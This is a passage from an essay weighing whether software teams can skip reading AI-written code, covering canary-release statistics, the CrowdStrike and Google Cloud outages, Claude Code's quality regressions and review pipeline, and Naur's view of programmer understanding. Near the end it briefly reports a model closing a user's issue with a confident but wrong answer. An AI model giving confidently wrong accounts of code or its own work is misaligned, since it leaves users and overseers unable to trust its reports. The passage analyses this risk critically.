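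If all 10,000 requests in the 1% stage succeed, the team can be 95% confident only that the new code fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests, as with the 10,000 orders that the shop ran through its old and new checkouts. After n requests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n, the chance of n successes in a row at failure rate p, drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a disastrous complication from an operation.

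The table treats each stage separately and assumes that it lasts a day.

| Share of customers | Requests | Failures per million still possible | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 | 10% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 30 | 63% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6 | 99% |

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests will probably not appear in the 1% stage, but it will occur about ten times a day after the full release. That is serious if each fault charges a customer twice, but hardly matters if the customer only has to reload a page.

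The 3/n bound applies only if there are no failures, and a real service always has some, for instance from dropped connections. If the old version fails on one request in 1,000, a canary of 10,000 requests should show about 10 failures even if the new code is perfect, and may easily show 5 or 15 by chance. Three extra failures from a new fault would go unnoticed, although the same fault would cause 300 a day after the full release.

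Agents make this harder because they produce more changes. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping ones can distort each other's results. A team that follows this advice and releases 20 times a day can give each canary at most 72 minutes. At 1% of traffic, each canary then receives about 500 requests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 6,000 per million. The team could send more customers to each canary, but then more people would encounter each fault. Combining several changes in one release would make it harder to find the one that caused a failure.

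Canaries are still worth having, because the faults that affect the most people are the easiest to detect. According to Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice.

### Reliability too high to measure

Some software has to be far more reliable than a shop's. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They argued that nobody can show such reliability by running the software, and two NASA researchers reached the same conclusion that year.

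*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

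Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a person with no prior opinion about a program, after seeing it run for t hours without failure, should put the probability of at least s more failure-free hours at t/(t + s). After one day without failure, the chance of a further week without failure is therefore only one in eight, and an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion such hours first. Other evidence, such as the record of similar programs, could justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found it too weak to make up the difference.

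Fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program running continuously on a million computers would hit such a fault about 200 times a year, but a one-day canary on 10,000 of them would have about a 0.5% chance of revealing it.

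There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for the same standard if a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini add that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is then whether the simulation and the test oracle are right. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability people can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

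These results weaken premise 4 only slightly for the shop, which can tolerate some failures. For flight control, they mean the premise can't substitute for knowing the code is right before anyone boards. They are also a problem for any program that changes constantly. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures gives confidence that it hasn't. A program that agents change 20 times a day never runs long enough between changes to provide that confidence.

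### CrowdStrike and Google Cloud

According to Google, new versions and new configurations trigger most of its incidents. In two outages at large companies, such a change reached everyone at once, even after automated checks or a staged release.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends this software small files that describe new kinds of attack. In one type of file, each description could use 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st position, which matches any value, so the software never tried to read the missing piece. The first files sent to customers had the wildcard too.

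On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that required a particular value in the 21st position. An automated validator let the file through because it assumed that the program would receive 21 values. When the program tried to read the missing 21st value, Windows crashed. The update crippled millions of computers (The Hacker News, 2024). About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again by 29 July.

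CrowdStrike had relied on testing from March and on several earlier releases that had caused no trouble, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Neither the testing nor those releases provided evidence about the 21st value. A canary release would have worked well because affected computers crashed almost immediately. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for these files, with a waiting period after each stage, but customers in the later stages wait longer for protection against new attacks.

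Google Cloud released the faulty code behind its June 2025 outage in stages, region by region. Google's full report on the outage appears in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, one of the affected customers. Google added the code on 29 May to the system that checks whether each request to its services is within the customer's limits. The rollout caused no problems because the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during that time.

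On 12 June, someone added a policy that contained blank fields by mistake. Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds because customers' limits apply globally. The code couldn't handle the blanks, so the checking system crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Google says a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, its trial environment, because the company turns flags on gradually, starting with internal projects.

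Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. They had built in a "red button" to switch off this part of the system, and had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region, where so many copies restarted at once that they overloaded the database. The outage lasted for hours in places even though Google responded unusually fast and had prepared a way to undo the change.

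Neither company blamed AI-written code in its report. In both cases the dangerous change was in data rather than program code, so a team that stages only its code releases would have been equally exposed. A test with an exact value in the 21st position would have caught one fault beforehand, and a test with a blank policy field would have caught the other.

### Claude Code and Amazon in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in the spring of 2026. One was meant to save time and money when a developer returned to a session after more than an hour. It should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had made its edits. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use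 by Anthropic's staff.

Counting failed requests would not have exposed this bug, because Claude still answered, but less well. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic released the faulty change on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* four days after the fix. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, crediting users who had sent specific examples with making it possible to find the problems.

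Another of the changes was an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the release, one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it. Premise 4 requires both noticing damage and undoing the change that caused it. These changes were easy to undo, but the damage was much harder to notice.

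*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, so an agent may have written the bug, though Anthropic hasn't said whether one did. People had reviewed the change and missed the bug, so the incident is also evidence against relying on review. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same change and the related code, the model found the bug. By October, the team was putting changes behind flags, trying them on employees first and releasing them gradually, and the share of changes it had to revert had fallen.

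The evidence from Amazon is disputed. Its shop had several outages in early 2026, including one that left customers unable to check out or see prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon had linked a "trend of incidents" partly to changes made with AI. The reference to AI disappeared from an internal document before the meeting about the outages, according to Fortune (2026), also citing the Financial Times.

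Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the mistake spread further than they should have, which is the kind of failure staged releases are meant to prevent. The Financial Times had connected a small disruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 to the AI coding tool Kiro, but GeekWire reports that Amazon attributes it to a person's mistake in setting access rights.

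So neither company has confirmed an outage caused by AI-written code. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies decide which incidents to explain in public and how to describe the cause.

### Faults that monitoring misses

Google Cloud describes the best case for a bad release as one where many requests soon return errors or become much slower. Many serious faults cause neither. For example, when the shop's `total > 49` mistake wrongly gives a customer free shipping, the customer still sees a normal confirmation page.

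The team could also compare the average shipping fee in the two groups. Say the shop has 20,000 orders a day, so the 1% stage gets 200. If two in five customers pay the 5-euro fee, the average is 2 euros, with random variation of about 17 cents. If the new code gave everyone free shipping, the average would drop to zero and the team would see it at once. If it wrongly removed the fee from only one order in a hundred, the average would drop by 5 cents, which the team couldn't distinguish from random variation.

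Silent data corruption is worse because it outlasts the faulty code. Suppose the new version charges the right amount but saves each total without the cents. Every page works, but three weeks later a customer who returns an order gets 49 euros back instead of 49.50. Switching off the flag stops new errors but doesn't repair the old records, and the team can restore the cents only if another copy exists, such as the card company's records. Comparing the shop's records with those every night would reveal the fault within a day.

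Production monitoring can record a data leak as a success. When Ben requests Anna's order and the shop shows it to him, the monitoring system records a fast, successful request. To detect the leak, the shop has to record who viewed whose order and search for mismatches. A rollback can then prevent further leaks, but Ben has already seen Anna's address.

Some harm appears only after the rollout ends. A server may run out of memory after a month, or slightly worse search results may make customers come back less often. A three-day rollout is too short to reveal either problem. The team could keep a small group of users on the old version for several months, but it would then have to maintain both versions.

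Faults that affect only a few users can go undetected at every stage. If 50 of the shop's 100,000 customers use a screen reader, a random 1% sample has a 60% chance of including none of them (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). After the full release, a checkout that fails for all 50 affects only 0.05% of customers, which is easy to miss in an average. The team would need to count this group's errors separately, which requires thinking of the group beforehand.

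Finally, a rollback restores the old version of the program but doesn't undo what the new version did. It can't recall an email or a parcel, or bring back a photo that the shop deleted without a copy. A smaller first stage harms fewer people, but the damage to them is just as permanent. Delaying such actions helps more, because it gives the team time to notice a mistake. For example, the shop could hold emails for an hour and keep deleted files for 30 days.

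### Who pays when users are the test

A team saves time by not reading its code, but when a fault gets through, customers do some of the checking the team skipped. If a new checkout charges a customer twice, the customer has to notice, complain and wait for a refund, and probably never agreed to test it.

The team can at least spread the risk among customers. If `in_rollout` used only the customer's number, the same 1% would get every change first. It also uses the flag's name, so each change starts with a different group. The team can also start with people who have some reason to accept the risk. Claude Code's changes go first to employees, then to users on its "latest" channel, and later to those on the stable channel. But employees aren't typical users, and Anthropic found that too few of its staff were using exactly the same version as the public. It promised to change that.

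CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where they receive its updates. A hospital can wait until others have tried an update, but some customers still have to receive it first. Anthropic reset usage limits for all its subscribers because the forgetting bug had probably drained them faster than normal. The reset restored some of the usage they had paid for, but it couldn't make up for the hours they had spent working with a worse tool.

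An outage can harm people who have no dealings with the company at fault. During Google's outage, Ventrata warned that some web orders and payments might not go through, so shoppers who had never bought anything from Google could be unable to pay. Some of Google's customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it in the same outage. Google's status page depended on the same systems, and its first public notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

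## What people learn by reading code

After a team rolls back a faulty release, someone still has to find the fault and fix it. The people who did this used to know the program partly from reading its code. Premise 5 is that, apart from catching bugs, reading code provided nothing that people still need.

### Naur on what programmers know

The classic argument against this premise is Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur holds that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of the program, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, a word he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For example, having Newton's theory of mechanics requires both knowing his laws and recognising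 that they apply to pendulums and planets.

Naur notes that people keep modifying a program because the world it deals with keeps changing. Suppose the web shop plans a summer sale with 20% off everything. A developer could treat the sale as a voucher that every customer gets automatically, or subtract the discount separately on the checkout, invoice and refund pages. Both versions can charge the same amounts and pass the same tests. Naur argues that such solutions may be equally correct and still differ greatly, because one fits the program's design and the other is a patch. Later changes become harder as patches accumulate.

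The shop calculates shipping from the price before any voucher, and the better choice here depends on whether its reason for doing so also applies to a sale. It may do this because most of its vouchers are apologies for late parcels. That reason doesn't apply to a sale, so a customer whose order is reduced from 55 to 44 euros should perhaps pay for shipping. Or it may do this because a parcel costs the same to send whatever the customer paid for the contents, in which case shipping should also be calculated from the price before the sale. The line `return reduced + shipping_fee(goods)` and the test that expects 45 euros are compatible with both reasons.

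According to Naur, people recognise similarities of this kind as they recognise faces or tunes, without being able to state the criteria. He concludes that nobody can write down a program's whole theory, so it exists only in people. In his terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and the death becomes visible only when somebody wants a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thinks that rebuilding the theory from the documents alone is strictly impossible, and that a new team should usually discard the code and solve the problem from scratch.

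He offers two cases from experience. In the first, a group that had written a compiler helped a second group extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group was highly motivated and had the full code and documentation, but several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made it ineffective.

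The second case is a 200,000-line system for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full-time for years, and they relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. Programmers at the sites that used it had its documentation and full guidance, but they regularly had problems that the first group could easily solve.

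Two anecdotes can't establish that something is impossible, and the step about faces and tunes is outdated. Computers now recognise both, although nobody wrote down the criteria, so a model may also recognise that a sale resembles a voucher. But neither a person nor a model can recover an unrecorded reason from the code, so a model can only guess why the shop treats vouchers as it does.

The second compiler group could read every line and still went wrong, so the argument doesn't simply favour reading either. Naur thought newcomers learn a program by working closely with people who already know it. On this view, reading a colleague's change is useful largely because the reader can question the colleague.

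Naur's advice to discard a dead program now takes much less work to follow. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Thariq Shihipar says he now favours rewrites. He adds that the old code may be the only copy of the specification, "because no one knows every branching part of the codebase." Naur wanted a rewrite so that the new team would understand its program. If agents do the rewriting, the team may get a new program without a theory of it, unless the new code follows the old as closely as Bun's did.

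### Checking a model's explanation

One reply to Naur is that people no longer have to keep a program's theory in their heads, because a model can explain any part of the program on request. This answers much of his evidence. The facilities the second compiler group overlooked were in the documentation, so a model could probably have pointed them out. Bronsdon already works roughly this way. A model checks the evidence his agents produce, and he asks the model about exceptions and decisions that need his judgement.

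It can be hard to notice when an explanation of code is wrong. If the explanation is about what the program does, a person can test it without reading the code by using it to make a prediction. Suppose a model's explanation is that vouchers never affect free shipping. If an order with 55 euros of goods qualifies for free shipping, it should then cost 45 euros with a 10-euro voucher. If the checkout charges 50, the explanation is wrong. A correct prediction is weaker evidence than a wrong one, for the same reasons that a passing test is weaker evidence than a failing one.

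An assurance that something doesn't matter is harder to check. A model might have told Bouchery's developer that the port number was arbitrary. A quick trial that only read from the database might have seemed to confirm this, even though the number also separated writes from reads.

Experiments on the program can't settle why somebody built it as they did. Both reasons for the voucher rule fit the same code, so someone has to find a record of the decision or ask a person who was there. Asking a second model is of limited help, because models often make the same mistakes. The people most likely to notice a wrong explanation are those who already know the program, such as the compiler's original developers. Teams without such people therefore depend most on a model's explanations and are least able to check them.

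### What reviewers talk about

Many people got to know their program through code review. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) attributes this to the accident that writing code used to take longer than reading it. Senior engineers could therefore keep up with what their juniors produced, and the whole team gradually learned how the system worked by reading each other's changes.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied why people at Microsoft review code. They watched and interviewed 17 people reviewing code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of both managers and programmers, but only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects. Most of these pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five were about security. Twice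 as many comments (29%) suggested improvements such as clearer code. The second most frequent category was questions and answers about what a change did and why.

The 14% may be too low. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments, so they left out any bug that a reviewer pointed out once and the author fixed without replying. A count also gives a comment about a variable's name the same weight as one that prevents an outage.

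All but one interviewee said they also reviewed code to learn or to pass on knowledge. One developer added his whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so everyone would know about his change. But only 12 comments were specifically about passing on knowledge, so the evidence that people learn from review comes mostly from their own accounts. *socialize the plan* (2026) lists similar benefits, including that people talk to each other. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, adds a benefit for managers, which is that conflict in a team was most likely to show up in code review.

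Review also left a record of developers' reasoning, some of which nobody can recover from the code. Bacchelli and Bird cite earlier work at Microsoft by Sutherland and Venolia, who found that review discussions center on the reasoning behind a design. If the voucher question came up in a pull request, a developer planning the summer sale can look up the answer. A team that stops discussing changes could have its agents save the reasons for each decision along with the code, but somebody still has to state them.

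Another of Bacchelli and Bird's results is a problem for the weak form of the argument, which keeps human reviewers for risky changes. Of the programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. They also rated finding defects as the purpose of review that needs the most understanding. A team that has people review only the risky changes will gradually end up with reviewers who don't know the surrounding code.

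### What reviewers miss

Human reviewers were never especially good at finding bugs. Some of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed complained that reviewers looked only for easy errors. A senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed a security problem. Bacchelli and Bird warn teams against relying on review to ensure quality.

More recently, according to Osmani, Anthropic found that an automated AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. He notes that most of those bugs had got past careful people reading the change, and suspects that code which fails in production often looks fine in a diff. The result doesn't show what share of all bugs people miss, because it leaves out the bugs they caught.

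Sometimes the fault is outside the changed lines. Anthropic describes a pull request that happened to touch code with a latent fault, which a person scanning the change wouldn't immediately have looked for. A reader who knew that code well might have looked for it, but an agent can read the surrounding files every time.

### How a change gets into Claude Code

Wang and Osmani describe how the Claude Code team reviewed code in October 2026. They say code review serves two purposes, finding problems before release and building a shared understanding of the code. The team has automated most of the work of finding problems. In Anthropic's main repository, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Claude Code has a separate repository, but its team faces similar pressure.

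Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. CI then repeats the checks on several platforms. Meanwhile, some agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. A failed check or an unresolved finding blocks the merge.

A classifier then sorts each change by risk, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some files always need a person's approval; paddo names billing, the automatic updater and the CI configuration, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The checks run again on the latest shared code before the merge. Afterwards the change goes out in stages behind a feature flag, while its author and an on-call engineer watch for problems.

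The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks how many people approve each change and how long changes wait for approval. It also tracks incidents and reverts, which undo merged changes. If either becomes more frequent, Wang says, the team has only moved the human work from review to repair.

The team took more than six months to get this far. Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, told Willison that people reviewed everything at first. The team then dropped human review for files where the AI reviewer was catching all the problems. It also adds changes that caused incidents to a collection of test cases for the AI reviewer. These precautions are sensible, but the team could compare the AI reviewer with people only while both were reviewing the same changes. Once people stop reviewing them, nobody may notice a bug that the AI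 reviewer misses until it causes trouble.

### What the revert rate measures

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code's repository more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is some of the best evidence that people on a team can read less of its code without an obvious loss of quality. It comes from the company that sells the tool, but few other teams have published anything comparable.

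The share of merges that are reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. If merges doubled and the share fell by 40%, reverts would rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The share also depends on the size of the changes. If an agent splits one faulty change into three pull requests and only one contains the fault, the team reverts one in three instead of one in one, although the program is no better.

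A count of reverts excludes faults that the team handles by switching off a flag or making another change, as well as faults that nobody has noticed. The bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning stayed in the product for 15 days in the spring. The team also had no comparison group, so newer models may explain part of the improvement.

More importantly for premise 5, the revert rate doesn't measure understanding. The rate could keep falling while a team forgot how its program works, as long as agents kept making good changes, but the lost understanding would matter if the agents could no longer do so.

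### "We don't think anyone needs to"

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026) quotes the team's stronger claim that "we don't think anyone needs to." People can instead ask Claude to explain whatever part they need.

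This claim is only that nobody needs a complete model, which is narrower than premise 5. Programmers on large systems have long managed with partial knowledge. The team also keeps code owners who personally review every change to the most critical parts of Claude Code. But for the outer layers, where the AI reviewer may be the only one to read a change, the claim is much closer to the premise.

InfoQ contrasts the claim with problems the team disclosed. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight, and the reviewer worked mostly on code that predated the change. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The team also says it still lacks one control. These problems show that the AI reviewer can waste a lot of work, but they don't show that a person with a fuller understanding would have prevented this.

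claudenews, a blog commenting on InfoQ's article, raises the more serious objection. If Claude both writes the code and explains it, how does the team notice when Claude is confidently wrong? The blog mentions a case where a model closed a user's issue with a neat answer that was wrong in a way that mattered to users. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but the question applies to any team that replaces its own knowledge with explanations from a model.

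In an anecdote from O'Reilly, Cat Wu hadn't got round to fixing a problem, so a teammate's Claude fixed it for her. She found out only when her own Claude noticed that the change had already landed. The anecdote can support either side, because she had lost track of her own task but an agent did tell her it was done.

Outside Anthropic, many people say they understand AI-written changes less well. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging. But 58% said they understood the intent and not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the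 code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people worry about this. Someone who isn't "very" confident may still be fairly confident, and feeling confident isn't the same as understanding. The answers suggest that a team can nominally keep human review and still lose much of the understanding. Only 22% said that their organisations tracked the defects that reached production, so most of these teams would have trouble finding out whether that loss mattered.

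### Work that needs understanding

Somebody has to choose what to test. Agents can propose tests, but a person who knows the program can also identify its weak points. For instance, someone who remembers that the refund page repeats the voucher calculation will ask for a test of refunds when the voucher rule changes.

Agents are also good at diagnosing failures when they have the right material. Claude Opus 4.7 could find the forgetting bug when given the faulty change, but engineers had already traced users' complaints to that change. Naur's fault-finders did this sort of tracing from memory. A team that can't navigate its own program without a model also has to wait if the model is unavailable during an outage.

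Judging whether a requirement is right depends more on knowing the shop than on knowing its code. Anthropic recommends that people focus on this judgment by asking whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable. They still need something that prompts them to think through the details. The question about the 55-euro order came up once when a colleague read the code and once when a developer listed test cases, and a team that stops reading code can still list test cases.

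Finally, someone has to answer for the result, and GitHub says it is the developer who presses the merge button. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those who answered, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. Photoroom's *Senior Claude reviewer is not a good use of engineering talent* argues that an engineer who can only approve work at the end has responsibility without control, because by then rejecting it feels like slowing everyone down. That is a reason to involve the responsible person while the team is still deciding what to build.

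If Ben has seen Anna's address, Anna will want to know how it happened and whether it can happen again. An engineer who knows the order page can answer from their own knowledge. Anyone else has to rely on a model's explanation, and needs a way to check it before passing it on to her.
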